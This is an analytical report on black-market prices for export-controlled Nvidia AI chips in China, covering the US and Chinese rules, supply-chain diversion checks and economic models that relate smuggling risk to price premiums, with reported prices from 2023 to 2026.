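# Black-market prices for export-controlled AI chips and what they show about smuggling

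## Which chips are restricted and how they are sold

AI accelerators are the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful ones to China, and for most of that time it has refused to grant any. Smugglers bring some into China anyway, and dealers there resell them on what traders and journalists call the gray market. The premium is the ratio of the gray-market price to the legal price of the same item elsewhere. It was about 1.5 in 2025, and by late 2026 gray-market prices were several times the US price.

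People draw opposite conclusions from a high premium on smuggled chips. If anyone could import the chips freely, they would sell in Shenzhen for roughly what they cost in California, so a wide price gap suggests that the controls are restricting supply. But the gap is also the smuggler's gross earnings, so a wider gap gives people more reason to smuggle. Judging whether the premium shows that the controls work, that smuggling is profitable, or both requires facts about the chips, the rules on both sides of the border and the companies that handle the goods in between.

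### The chips

Nearly all the AI chips in this trade are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the US company Nvidia. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images for games, which requires doing the same small calculation on many numbers at once. GPUs also suit AI models, which consist largely of matrix multiplications that can be split up in the same way.

Manufacturers typically mount eight of these chips in one data-centre server, join them with fast links so that they can work on a single model together, and add ordinary processors, memory and network cards. Gray-market dealers quote prices for both single chips and whole eight-chip servers, and the two are easy to confuse.

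US regulators rate a chip by its "total processing performance". Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

total processing performance = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number)

The formula includes a 2 because each step is two operations. An H100, the usual yardstick, can do about 990 trillion steps a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a result of roughly 15,800. If a chip can handle numbers of several lengths, the highest result counts. The models that recur in this trade rank as follows, based on Nvidia's published peak rates.

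| Model | Processing performance (H100 = 1) | What it is | US licence needed for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | Slowed-down relative of the H100, made for China | Since April 2025 |
| A100 | 0.3 | Data-centre chip of 2020 | Since August 2022 |
| RTX 5090 | 0.4 | Gaming card of 2025 | Since launch |
| H100 | 1 | Data-centre chip of 2022 | Since August 2022 |
| H200 | 1 | H100 with more and faster memory | Since launch; approval possible since January 2026 |
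| B200 | 2.3 | First chip of the Blackwell generation | Since October 2023, before its release |
| B300 | 3.5 | Later Blackwell chip | Since launch |

The B300 is faster than the B200 at arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, but the two are about equal on 8-bit numbers. Unlike the data-centre chips, the RTX 5090 is a card for home computers, and it has far less memory. Its predecessor, the RTX 4090, already exceeded the US performance limit, and the 5090 is faster.

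"Restricted accelerator" here means any chip that needs a US licence for export to China, or a server built around such chips. The term includes the H20 and the H200, even though the US government now grants some licences for both.

### The American rules

In August 2022 the US government imposed a licence requirement on A100s and H100s bound for China, Hong Kong, Macau or Russia, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued the first public rule in October 2022. It required a licence for a chip only if the chip both scored 4,800 or more on processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia slowed the links and sold China the A800 and H800, which were otherwise nearly identical to the restricted models.

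BIS closed that gap in October 2023. A chip now needs a licence if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has enough performance per square millimetre. A lower tier of control begins at a score of 2,400. The same revision extended licensing to many other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and to companies with a Chinese parent wherever they operate.

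Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,370. It is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, which often matters more for running a trained model. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed (Nvidia, 2025). The administration promised licences in July and granted the first in August. H20 revenue under those licences was about $60 million, according to Nvidia's annual report, compared with $4.6 billion of H20 sales in early 2025, before the requirement took effect.

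The United States approved H200 sales to China in stages, so press reports give different dates for the approval. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow sales to approved Chinese customers. BIS issued the rule on 13 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, and it took effect on publication two days later. Nvidia received its first H200 licence, for small amounts, in February.

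The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a performance score under 21,000 and a memory speed below a set limit. The H200 qualifies and the B200 does not. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to US customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment. Because the chips come from Taiwan, sending them through the United States for testing also makes them subject to a 25% import tariff. Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States, so BIS still presumes denial for an H200 that goes to China from a third country.

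The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned buyers. It also requires licences for chips in data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

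### The Chinese limits

China also limits imports of H200s that the US has licensed for export, because it wants its technology companies to depend less on US suppliers. Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 even after Washington allowed them, which probably explains much of that $60 million figure.

China's limits on imports became formal with the H200. The first units entered in the summer of 2026 under Chinese import licences that officials grant case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each company's US-licensed allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips apiece, had to stay outside the mainland. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that by early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, in a report AsiaOne carried as *Nvidia chips pile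 up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a licensed chip in a Hong Kong warehouse has already met every US requirement.

The 600,000 figure deserves some caution. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either Nvidia sold most of the stockpile in earlier quarters, or some of it did not come through licensed sales, or the count is too high. Kress also said that Nvidia had stopped these shipments, but gave no reason.

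When an H200 sells in Shanghai in late 2026 for far more than its legal price, US controls are only part of the cause, because the Chinese government is restricting chips that Washington has already allowed to be exported. A premium on the B200 or B300 is better evidence of the effect of US controls, because those chips have no realistic route to a US licence.

People who get chips out of other countries face much more legal risk than those who sell or use them in China. The US applies its export rules to resale within foreign countries, so on paper a dealer in Shenzhen who resells a smuggled H100 is breaking US law, but US agencies have no power to enforce that there. Buying and selling the chips has not been illegal under Chinese law, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect and comes from how openly they are traded. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) describes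 a university procurement result from October 2026 that lists two H200 cards with their prices in yuan. Some H200s had entered China with permission by then, so those two may not have been smuggled. Bringing in a chip without Beijing's approval may well breach Chinese customs rules, even if selling it later does not.

### From Nvidia to the end customer

Nvidia designs its chips and has other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, manufacture them. Nvidia (2026) divides its buyers into direct customers, such as server makers, distributors and big cloud companies, and indirect customers, who buy through them. In the quarter to July 2026, giant cloud and internet companies accounted for $48.7 billion of Nvidia's $89.0 billion in data-centre revenue. They buy in bulk and mostly run the machines themselves. The other $40.3 billion came from smaller AI cloud firms, industry and other enterprises.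 Long chains of resale are more likely in these sales.

In a long supply chain, Nvidia sells chips to a server maker such as Dell or Super Micro, which sells finished servers to a distributor. The distributor holds stock, extends credit and supplies a reseller, often a local firm that also installs equipment. The reseller then sells the servers to the company that will run them in a data centre. A server containing a controlled chip is itself controlled, so the licence rules apply to every sale in the chain.

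Each company in the supply chain is responsible for the exports, re-exports and transfers it makes. Whether it needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use. In practice, Nvidia checks the server maker, the server maker checks the distributor, the distributor checks the reseller, and the reseller is supposed to check the customer. Each looks for signs of diversion, which is when a chip moves from its declared buyer or destination to a forbidden one.

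The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* in May 2025. Sellers should find out when the buyer was incorporated, who owns it and whether its data centre could run the equipment, according to the summary in Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted industry guidance on preventing diversion*. A suitable data centre is the hardest of these to fake, because a rack of AI servers needs far more electricity and cooling than a rented office has. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises banks to look for payments from companies that appear nowhere in the shipping papers, and for newly formed firms that suddenly move large sums across borders. Another law firm, Reed Smith, warns clients against "self-blinding", or choosing not to ask, which can bring civil or criminal penalties.

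These checks get weaker each time a chip is resold, partly because each seller sees only the next buyer. A customer's billing address also reveals little about where the chips are. In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia booked $10.1 billion of revenue from customers invoiced in Singapore, but the goods were "almost always shipped elsewhere", according to the company's filing, quoted in Fortune (2025). This is ordinary business rather than a sign of smuggling, since nearly all of the controlled data-centre products billed there belonged to US-based customers.

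The type of company also changes along the supply chain. Nvidia and the big server makers have compliance departments and shareholders, and they depend on the US market. A small reseller in a third country may have been founded last year, may have no assets in the United States, and can close and reopen under another name. Criminal liability requires knowing or wilful misconduct, which gives some protection to an upstream seller whose customer presented plausible documents. Most checking happens at the time of sale. BIS officers visit some declared end users afterwards, but a server can be moved after the visit.

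Licensing added little scrutiny on the routes that mattered for smuggling. Until 19 November 2026, a seller could ship a B200 server to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence, as long as the buyer had no Chinese parent and the seller had no reason to think the server would be sent on to another country. The first leg of a transshipment, in which goods pass through a third country on the way to their real destination, could therefore be lawful for the seller. BIS had no application to review, so only the seller had looked into the buyer.

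## What a price premium can reveal in theory

Economists developed most of the theory of smuggling to explain the drug trade, and it applies to servers with few changes. In this theory, the price of a banned good reflects suppliers' costs and risks, plus any extra they can charge when few of them can deliver. A gray-market price sets an upper limit on some quantities, such as the share of shipments that authorities seize, but it does not give the actual value of any of them.

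### From risk to price

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that offenders choose much as other people do. A person commits an offence if its expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes to that person, exceeds what the same time and money would bring elsewhere. If the offence brings in Y, the chance of conviction is p and the punishment is worth f in money, then

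expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U is the value the person puts on a given income. Raising either p or f makes the offence less attractive, but by how much depends on the person's attitude to risk. Suppose the chance of conviction doubles and the punishment halves. The average loss stays the same, yet a cautious person would prefer the new arrangement and a gambler the old one. Becker concluded that risky trades pay relatively well if the people in them dislike risk, and relatively badly if they enjoy it. Two groups of smugglers who face identical odds may therefore charge different prices.

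*Risks and Prices* (Reuter and Kleiman, 1986) applied this reasoning to drug markets. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) restates the argument that dealers are in business to make money, so they pass the costs of enforcement on to their customers. Those costs include payment for the risk of prison, just as miners earn more than people who do similar work above ground. If dealers face a 50% chance of a prison term that they would want $500,000 to serve, each will want an extra $250,000 for taking part.

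### The price formula

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, turned this into a formula for the price. Assume free entry, so that anyone who expects a profit can start smuggling and competition drives the expected profit down to zero. A smuggler buys a server at the legal price and pays for handling, which covers freight, middlemen and hiding the destination. Authorities seize some servers on the way, and the smuggler sells the rest. The smuggler breaks even when

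gray-market price = (legal price + handling cost + expected punishment per server) / (1 − interception rate)

Smugglers earn nothing from seized servers, so they have to recover the cost of those servers from the ones that arrive. This is why the cost per server sent is divided by the share that arrives. If authorities seize a third of all shipments, smugglers must send 1.5 servers for each one they deliver.

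In a hypothetical case, a server costs $400,000 legally, handling adds $60,000, expected punishment adds $50,000, and authorities intercept 5% of shipments. The price comes to $510,000 / 0.95, or about $537,000, which is a premium of 1.34. Of the $137,000 absolute markup, $60,000 pays for handling and the other $77,000 is risk compensation, made up of $50,000 for punishment and about $27,000 for lost servers. If authorities intercept half of all shipments instead, the price is $1.02 million and the premium is 2.55.

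The $1.02 million figure artificially holds expected punishment at $50,000. In Becker and colleagues' version, a smuggler who is caught loses the goods and also faces a penalty, so expected punishment rises with the chance of capture. An expected punishment of $50,000 at 5% interception implies a penalty worth $1 million for each server caught. At 50% interception, that penalty would raise the expected punishment to $500,000 and the price to $1.92 million.

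For chips, it makes sense to consider seizure and punishment separately. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) states that "detection is easier than interception", because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier deliveries. A smuggler may deliver every server and still go to prison two years later. Such prosecutions raise the price by increasing the punishment smugglers expect, and they may deter the next shipment, but the servers already delivered stay in China.

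Interception should also affect the price of chips more than the price of drugs. Traffickers can replace a lost drug shipment cheaply because drugs cost so little at the source, but replacing a lost server can cost $400,000.

Handling costs respond to enforcement too. In Becker and colleagues' model, smugglers choose how much to spend on avoiding capture, and they spend more when penalties increase. So a low interception rate does not prove that enforcement is ineffective, since the threat of seizure may be pushing smugglers onto slow and expensive routes. For drugs, however, Pollack and Reuter (2014) found in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* that prohibition raises prices a great deal, but they saw little evidence that tougher enforcement raises them further.

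The model also shows why large profits on completed deals are weak evidence that smuggling is profitable on average. When authorities intercept half of all servers, a smuggler whose server gets through and who escapes punishment spends $460,000 and receives $1.02 million, a gain of $560,000. Yet the average smuggler makes nothing. Harsher punishment widens the gap between successful and average profits, because it raises the price on every sale but only smugglers who are caught pay the penalty.

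### When few channels can deliver

Free entry is a strong assumption. Caulkins and Reuter argue that when demand for a new drug is growing fast, smuggling capacity may not keep up, because people mostly learn the trade by working with someone already in it. If the number of users grows at rate *a* and selling capacity grows at a slower rate *b*, the number of users per unit of capacity grows exponentially at rate *a* − *b*.

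Something similar is plausible for chips. A smuggling channel needs a buyer that can pass a supplier's checks, enough credit to pay for servers in bulk, and trusted contacts in China. A newcomer cannot put these together in a month. While the existing channels are full, the price rises until enough customers drop out, and the smugglers who can deliver earn a scarcity rent on top of their break-even price.

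The illustrative server can therefore reach $1.02 million in very different ways.

| Interception rate | Expected punishment | Break-even price | Scarcity rent | Gray-market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50,000 | $1,020,000 | None | $1,020,000 |
| 5% | $509,000 | $1,020,000 | None | $1,020,000 |
| 20% | $150,000 | $762,500 | $257,500 | $1,020,000 |
| 5% | $50,000 | $537,000 | $483,000 | $1,020,000 |

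An observer cannot tell from the price alone which row applies. If authorities intercept half of all shipments, two servers leave the legal supply chain for every one that reaches a buyer, but if scarcity rent explains the price, nearly every server arrives and the smuggler keeps $483,000 on each.

Further enforcement would also have different effects in the two cases. Suppose the expected punishment rises by $100,000 while interception stays at 5%. With free entry, the price rises by about $105,000. With full channels, demand and capacity determine the price, so it stays the same and the smugglers' rent shrinks by about $105,000. To raise the price in that case, authorities would have to close a channel or frighten its operators into quitting. Growth in demand raises the price when channels are full, but with free entry and constant costs it only brings in more servers.

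Some smugglers can earn a rent even where entry is open. Becker and colleagues consider suppliers with unequal costs. The price has to cover the costs of the highest-cost supplier the market still needs, so suppliers with lower costs keep the difference. Becker and colleagues think enforcement raises the price more when it targets high-cost suppliers who are close to giving up than when it targets low-cost ones.

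### Why demand matters

Higher prices reduce smuggling only so far as buyers respond to them. The usual measure is the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is the same at every price, then

new volume / old volume = (new price / old price)^elasticity

Suppose dealers sell 1,000 servers at $500,000 each, for total revenue of $500 million, and the price then triples.

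| Elasticity | Servers sold | Change in volume | Smugglers' revenue | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 577 | −42% | $866 million | +73% |
| −1 | 333 | −67% | $500 million | None |
| −2 | 111 | −89% | $167 million | −67% |

When demand is inelastic (an elasticity between 0 and −1), tougher enforcement cuts the flow of servers but increases the total amount buyers spend on them. In the free-entry model, all of that money goes toward buying, moving and replacing servers and compensating smugglers for risk, so more resources go into smuggling. A government that cares only about how much computing power reaches China might accept this, but it should still expect smugglers to be better funded.

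The right elasticity for smuggled chips is uncertain. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from a Washington think tank, argues that US chips perform better than those legally available in China, are in greater supply and have more mature software. With such poor substitutes, buyers will accept large price increases. But a Chinese company can sometimes rent computing power abroad, use domestic chips or postpone a project. These options get easier with time, so demand is probably less elastic over a few months than over several years, and a price spike may bring smugglers a windfall at first but drive away customers later. A company that spends a fixed annual budget on smuggled servers has an elasticity of exactly −1. The central estimate for drugs, about −0.5, gives little guidance because drug buyers are so different from chip buyers.

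Elasticity can also help show whether one group controls the trade. A single smuggling ring that faced an elasticity of −2 would maximise its profit by charging twice its costs, or about $1.07 million for the illustrative server at 5% interception. If demand were inelastic at the current price, the ring could earn more by raising the price and selling fewer servers. Inelastic demand would therefore be evidence of competing smugglers rather than a monopoly.

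### Price and volume together

Price alone may not show whether demand or supply has changed, but data on sales volume would make it much easier to tell. A change in demand normally moves price and volume in the same direction, while a change in supply moves them in opposite directions.

| Price | Volume | What most likely changed | Examples of causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Demand rose | More AI projects; loss of a legal substitute |
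| Up | Down | Supply shrank | More seizures; heavier penalties; closed channels |
| Down | Up | Supply grew | New channels; less risk; cheaper handling |
| Down | Down | Demand fell | More legal imports; better Chinese chips; a newer model on the way |

These readings show only which of the two forces is stronger. If demand surges while authorities close a few channels, price and volume may both rise. The crackdown will then look like a failure, even though volume would have risen further without it.

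In at least one reported case, prices in this trade fell as volume rose. According to the Financial Times report *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (2025), the price of racks of B200 servers fell after large supplies arrived, and one distributor told the newspaper there was "no shortage."

The price rises of 2026 are harder to classify. *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China* (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026) attributed a near-doubling to both strong demand and a smuggling crackdown. In June, two outlets interpreted the same Financial Times report on rising prices differently. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* described a US crackdown and a Chinese customs freeze cutting supply. TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026) emphasised continued strong demand despite US enforcement. Fewer servers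 were arriving than before if supply was the stronger force, but more were arriving if demand was. Both accounts fit the prices equally well, and neither can be checked without an estimate of volume.

Even data on volume would not always reveal the original cause. Caulkins and Reuter describe "enforcement swamping", in which a market outgrows the agencies policing it. If volume grows tenfold and enforcement only fivefold, the risk per unit halves. The price can then fall while volume rises. This looks like an improvement in supply, even though growing demand started it.

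The formula also describes a market that has settled, and a price quoted a few weeks after a large arrest may not last. High prices attract new smugglers, who need time to set up. Existing smugglers may be slow to react to higher risks, because people misjudge probabilities and high margins can keep those who do in business for a while. How many months or years a price spike lasts is therefore better evidence about the supply of smuggling channels than how high it goes.

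### Dollars matter more than the ratio

Most reports give the premium as a ratio or a percentage. The markup in dollars is usually a better guide for a smuggler deciding whether to ship a server, because much of the cost and risk of a shipment does not depend on the value of the chips inside. The example below keeps handling costs at $60,000, expected punishment at $50,000 and the chance of interception at 5%, and changes only the legal price.

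| Legal price | Break-even price | Premium | Absolute markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $221,000 | 2.21 | $121,000 |
| $400,000 | $537,000 | 1.34 | $137,000 |
| $800,000 | $958,000 | 1.20 | $158,000 |

The smuggler expects to break even on all three servers, so the incentive to ship each one is the same, even though the premium is much higher on the cheapest server than on the most expensive. A server with a higher premium can even be less profitable to smuggle. Under these assumptions, the smuggler loses an average of $17,500 on a $50,000 server sold at a premium of 3, or $150,000, but makes an average profit of $60,000 on a $400,000 server sold at a premium of 1.5.

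Costs that do not depend on the value of the goods also push buyers who want computing power towards the newest, most powerful chips, because these costs more than double the price of the cheap server but add only a fifth to the price of the expensive one. The number of smuggled chips could therefore fall while the total computing power they supply rises.

The ratio is still useful because some smuggling costs, such as interest on borrowed money, middlemen's commissions and losses from seizure, grow with the value of the server. A smuggler who is short of cash rather than safe routes will also care about the return on each dollar invested. Caulkins and Reuter contrast an "additive" model of drug prices, in which an extra dollar of cost early in the chain adds about a dollar to the final price, with a "multiplicative" one, in which a given percentage increase early in the chain raises the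 final price by the same percentage. They think the truth may lie in between, and the same is likely for chips. If a server's legal price rose by $100,000, the additive model would predict a similar dollar rise in China and therefore a lower percentage premium, while the multiplicative model would predict an unchanged percentage premium.

The markup also has to cover payments to everyone between the legal seller and the final buyer. A $200,000 markup is attractive to one person, but less so when split among a front company, a freight agent, a financier and two dealers.

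### Does a low premium mean leaky controls?

*The U.S. Charged a Supermicro Co-Founder With Smuggling*, a spring 2026 commentary from Live in the Future, calls a 50% premium on H100 servers "strikingly low". It argues that the premium would be 100% to 200% or higher if enforcement were severely limiting supply.

Part of this holds up. If smugglers pay roughly the legal price and expect at least to break even, the premium puts a ceiling on the interception rate:

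interception rate ≤ 1 − 1 / premium

A premium of 1.5 is good evidence that most shipments get through. It implies that authorities intercept at most a third of them, even if handling is free and smugglers have no fear of prison. If handling and the risk of prison add the illustrative $60,000 and $50,000 to the cost of a $400,000 server, the maximum falls to 15%.

A low premium does not show that many shipments are being sent. A premium of 1.5 is compatible with a few thousand smuggled chips a year or with several hundred thousand, depending on demand at that price. Weak demand can also keep the premium low. Before April 2025, legal H20s must have satisfied some Chinese companies that would otherwise have looked for smuggled H100s. The commentary says cocaine's price rises by 600% to 1,200% between production and street sale, but comparing percentages hides the size of the markup in dollars.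 Cocaine costs very little to make, so even a modest dollar markup is a huge percentage, while a 50% markup on a $400,000 server is $200,000.

TechRadar went further in its account of another Financial Times investigation, treating low rental prices in China as a sign of widespread smuggling. Four small Chinese cloud providers were charging about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with around $10 in the United States. But smuggling adds costs, so it cannot by itself make a chip cheaper in China than in the United States. Some of those A100s may have entered legally before August 2022, and cheap electricity or a glut of rental capacity could also explain the low rates. The rates do suggest that A100s were not scarce in China at the time, but they do not show how the chips got there.

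### Does a high premium mean more smuggling?

The opposite reading is just as common. Tom's Hardware wrote in 2025 that "massive demand and prices" made smuggling Nvidia chips extremely profitable.

Whether a higher price accompanies more smuggling depends on why the price rose. If it rose because authorities were seizing more servers or jailing more people, the increase only covers the added risk. Expected profit in the free-entry model stays at zero and buyers purchase less, so smuggling falls. If the price rose because buyers wanted more chips, smugglers who already have channels earn a rent, which attracts others. Smuggling then increases too, at least once the newcomers have set up.

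Tighter rules can raise the price of smuggled chips while either increasing or reducing the volume. Epoch AI argues that the licence requirement for the H20 increased the incentive to smuggle. The rule removed a legal substitute, and some of the H20's customers turned to the gray market. That raises both the price and the volume of smuggled chips, even if total imports of computing power, legal and illegal, go down. A rule that made it harder to divert servers in Malaysia would also raise the price but reduce the volume.

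A very high premium also limits the possible interception rate less than a low one does. In November 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported prices of five to six times the US level. At those prices, the interception rate could be at most 80% to 83%, which rules out almost nothing. Interception alone is still an unlikely explanation, because at five times the US price, authorities would have to seize four servers for every one that reached a buyer, and seizures on that scale would be hard to miss.

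## Reported gray-market prices from 2023 to 2026

Most published prices for restricted accelerators in China originated in a few news investigations, chiefly by Reuters and the Financial Times, which other outlets repeated. For example, DIGITIMES's *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels* gives the Financial Times's price for B200 servers, so the two articles count as one observation. Reporters usually asked traders what they were charging and only occasionally saw a contract.

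### Prices before the 2026 rise

In June 2023, Reuters reporters looked for A100s in Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics district. Two vendors offered them small numbers of the chips at $20,000 each, double the usual price, according to the Reuters passage that TechPowerUp quotes. The vendors did not advertise the chips, and buyers had to ask discreetly.

The 2024 reports concern whole servers. Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* described an appliance company in eastern China that ordered 300 eight-chip H100 servers for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. That is $400,000 a server, or $50,000 a chip. Epoch AI's *chip smuggling* lists what appears to be the same order in a table of reported deals, along with two others of about 2,000 and 4,800 chips. Those two orders resold for $103 million and $230 million, also roughly $50,000 a chip.

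The legal price of an H100 server is less certain. Epoch AI seems to value most of the H100s in its table at $25,000 each, or $200,000 for eight, but a server contains other expensive parts. In the 4,800-chip deal, the original cost was $180 million, or $300,000 a server. Gray-market H100 servers in 2024 therefore sold for between 1.3 and 2 times the legal price.

Financing records offer a rough check on the $400,000 figure. China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026) relays a Reuters investigation of a Chinese central-bank registry that tracks equipment used to secure financing. Five leasing agreements from May to December 2024 covered up to 512 servers with a declared value of 1.42 billion yuan, or about 2.8 million yuan ($406,000) each. The records do not show that the servers held restricted chips. The computing power listed for one batch is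 consistent with H100s, but also with H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Borrowers may also have had reason to declare a high value.

The Financial Times had stronger evidence for the B200. Its July 2025 investigation, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, drew on dozens of sales contracts as well as company filings and interviews. A B200 server cost more than 4 million yuan in mid-May, when large quantities first reached China, and 3 to 3.5 million yuan by July. The newspaper put the July price about 50% above the average US price of similar products, which implies a US price of around $320,000. If the US price was the same in May, the Chinese price that month was about 1.85 times as high.

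In January 2026, shortly after Chinese customs began holding H200 chips at the border, the South China Morning Post reported that resellers valued eight-chip H200 servers at about $330,000. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* (2026) puts this at 50% above Nvidia's official price for China, which implies a price of about $220,000. The report was about buyers' enquiries rather than completed sales.

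### The B300 and the full price record

The most complete price record is for the B300 server, which also holds eight chips. Pan and colleagues, who interviewed four anonymous industry sources for Reuters, put its price at about 4 million yuan in late 2025 and 7 million in April 2026. Traders told the Financial Times in June that the price had risen from 4 million to more than 8 million in six months, as quoted in OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*.

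The steepest rise came later. *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), gives Shenzhen quotes of more than 15 million yuan in September and more than 17 million on 10 October. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported $2.8 million on 9 November, and Ferreira reported up to $3.4 million on 26 November. In early December, sellers were asking about 22 million yuan.

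Prices for older and smaller products also rose. Tom's Hardware cites the Financial Times's figures for A100 servers, and TechSpot's *Nvidia chip smugglers are now buying in Europe* (2026) cites the newspaper's figures for the RTX 5090 gaming card.

The table converts all prices at 6.83 yuan to the dollar, the rate Reuters used in April 2026. The market rate was about 7.16 in July 2025 and 6.7 in October 2026, so using a single rate throws the conversions off by at most 5%. Where a report gives only a percentage, the legal price is calculated from it. The table compares the November B300 prices with the $550,000 price from earlier in the year.

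| Date | Item | Gray-market price (yuan) | Legal price | Premium | Absolute markup | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | A100 chip | 137,000 | $10,000 | 2.0 | $10,000 | Reuters, via TechPowerUp |
| 2024 | H100 server | 2.7 million | $200,000–$300,000 | 1.3–2.0 | $100,000–$200,000 | Liu; legal price from Epoch AI |
| May 2025 | B200 server | Over 4 million | About $320,000 | 1.85 | $270,000 | Financial Times |
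| July 2025 | B200 server | 3–3.5 million | About $320,000 | 1.5 | $160,000 | Financial Times |
| January 2026 | H200 server | 2.3 million | $220,000 (China) | 1.5 | $110,000 | South China Morning Post, via Tom's Hardware |
| Late 2025 | B300 server | 4 million | $500,000 | 1.2 | $86,000 | Reuters: Pan and colleagues |
| April 2026 | B300 server | 7 million | $550,000 | 1.9 | $475,000 | Reuters: Pan and colleagues |
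| June 2026 | B300 server | Over 8 million | $400,000 | 2.9 | $770,000 | Financial Times, via OODA Loop |
| September 2026 | B300 server | Over 15 million | $550,000 | 4.0 | $1.6 million | 财经杂志 |
| 10 October 2026 | B300 server | Over 17 million | $550,000 | 4.5 | $1.9 million | 财经杂志 |
| 9 November 2026 | B300 server | 19 million | $550,000 | 5.1 | $2.3 million | Downing |
| 26 November 2026 | B300 server | Up to 23 million | $550,000 | 6.2 | $2.9 million | Ferreira |
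| Late 2025 | A100 server | 200,000 | None | – | – | Financial Times, via Tom's Hardware |
| Mid-2026 | A100 server | Up to 600,000 | None | – | – | Financial Times, via Tom's Hardware |
| Mid-2026 | RTX 5090 card | 20,000 | $1,999 | 1.5 | $930 | Financial Times, via TechSpot |
| December 2026 | RTX 5090 card | 50,000 | $1,999 | 3.7 | $5,300 | Financial Times, via TechSpot |

The legal price for the RTX 5090 is Nvidia's 2025 launch price. Shops often charge more than that for gaming cards, so the true premiums are probably lower. The Financial Times reported that the price of a third Blackwell product, the RTX 6000 Pro workstation card, rose from about 50,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to as much as 130,000 by June.

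An A100 server has no useful legal price, since Nvidia has moved on to newer chips. At the 2023 quote, eight A100s alone would have cost $160,000. In late 2025 a whole server cost about $29,000, a normal decline for ageing hardware, but the price then tripled within months. Obsolete chips do not usually become more expensive, so this is good evidence of a general shortage of computing power in China, not just demand for Nvidia's newest chips.

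### Why the reported premiums disagree

In late 2026, some reports put the B300 premium at 2.5 to 4 times, while Ferreira put it at 5 to 6 times. They differ largely because their figures for the server's US price range from about $400,000 to $1.2 million. The early-December price of 22 million yuan ($3.2 million) is compatible with all of these premiums.

| US price used for comparison | Premium | Absolute markup |
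|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 8.1 | $2.8 million |
| $550,000 | 5.9 | $2.7 million |
| $800,000 | 4.0 | $2.4 million |
| $1.2 million | 2.7 | $2.0 million |

Tripling the US comparison price cuts the premium by two-thirds but reduces the dollar markup by only 28%. When the Chinese price is this high, errors in the US price affect the markup much less than the premium. In late 2025, when the two prices were close, such errors affected the markup more.

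Several things could explain the range of US prices. The Financial Times's $400,000 is the typical retail price of the DGX B300, which Nvidia sells under its own brand, while Reuters's $550,000 came from two industry sources and covers B300 servers in general. Servers also differ in memory, storage and network cards. Tom's Hardware describes a memory shortage in 2026 that was raising costs throughout the AI hardware trade, so a price from early in the year could soon be out of date.

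The highest figures may reflect what a US customer has to pay for quick delivery, since a list price means little to a buyer who would have to wait months for the server. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Colette Kress said in November that demand far exceeded supply.

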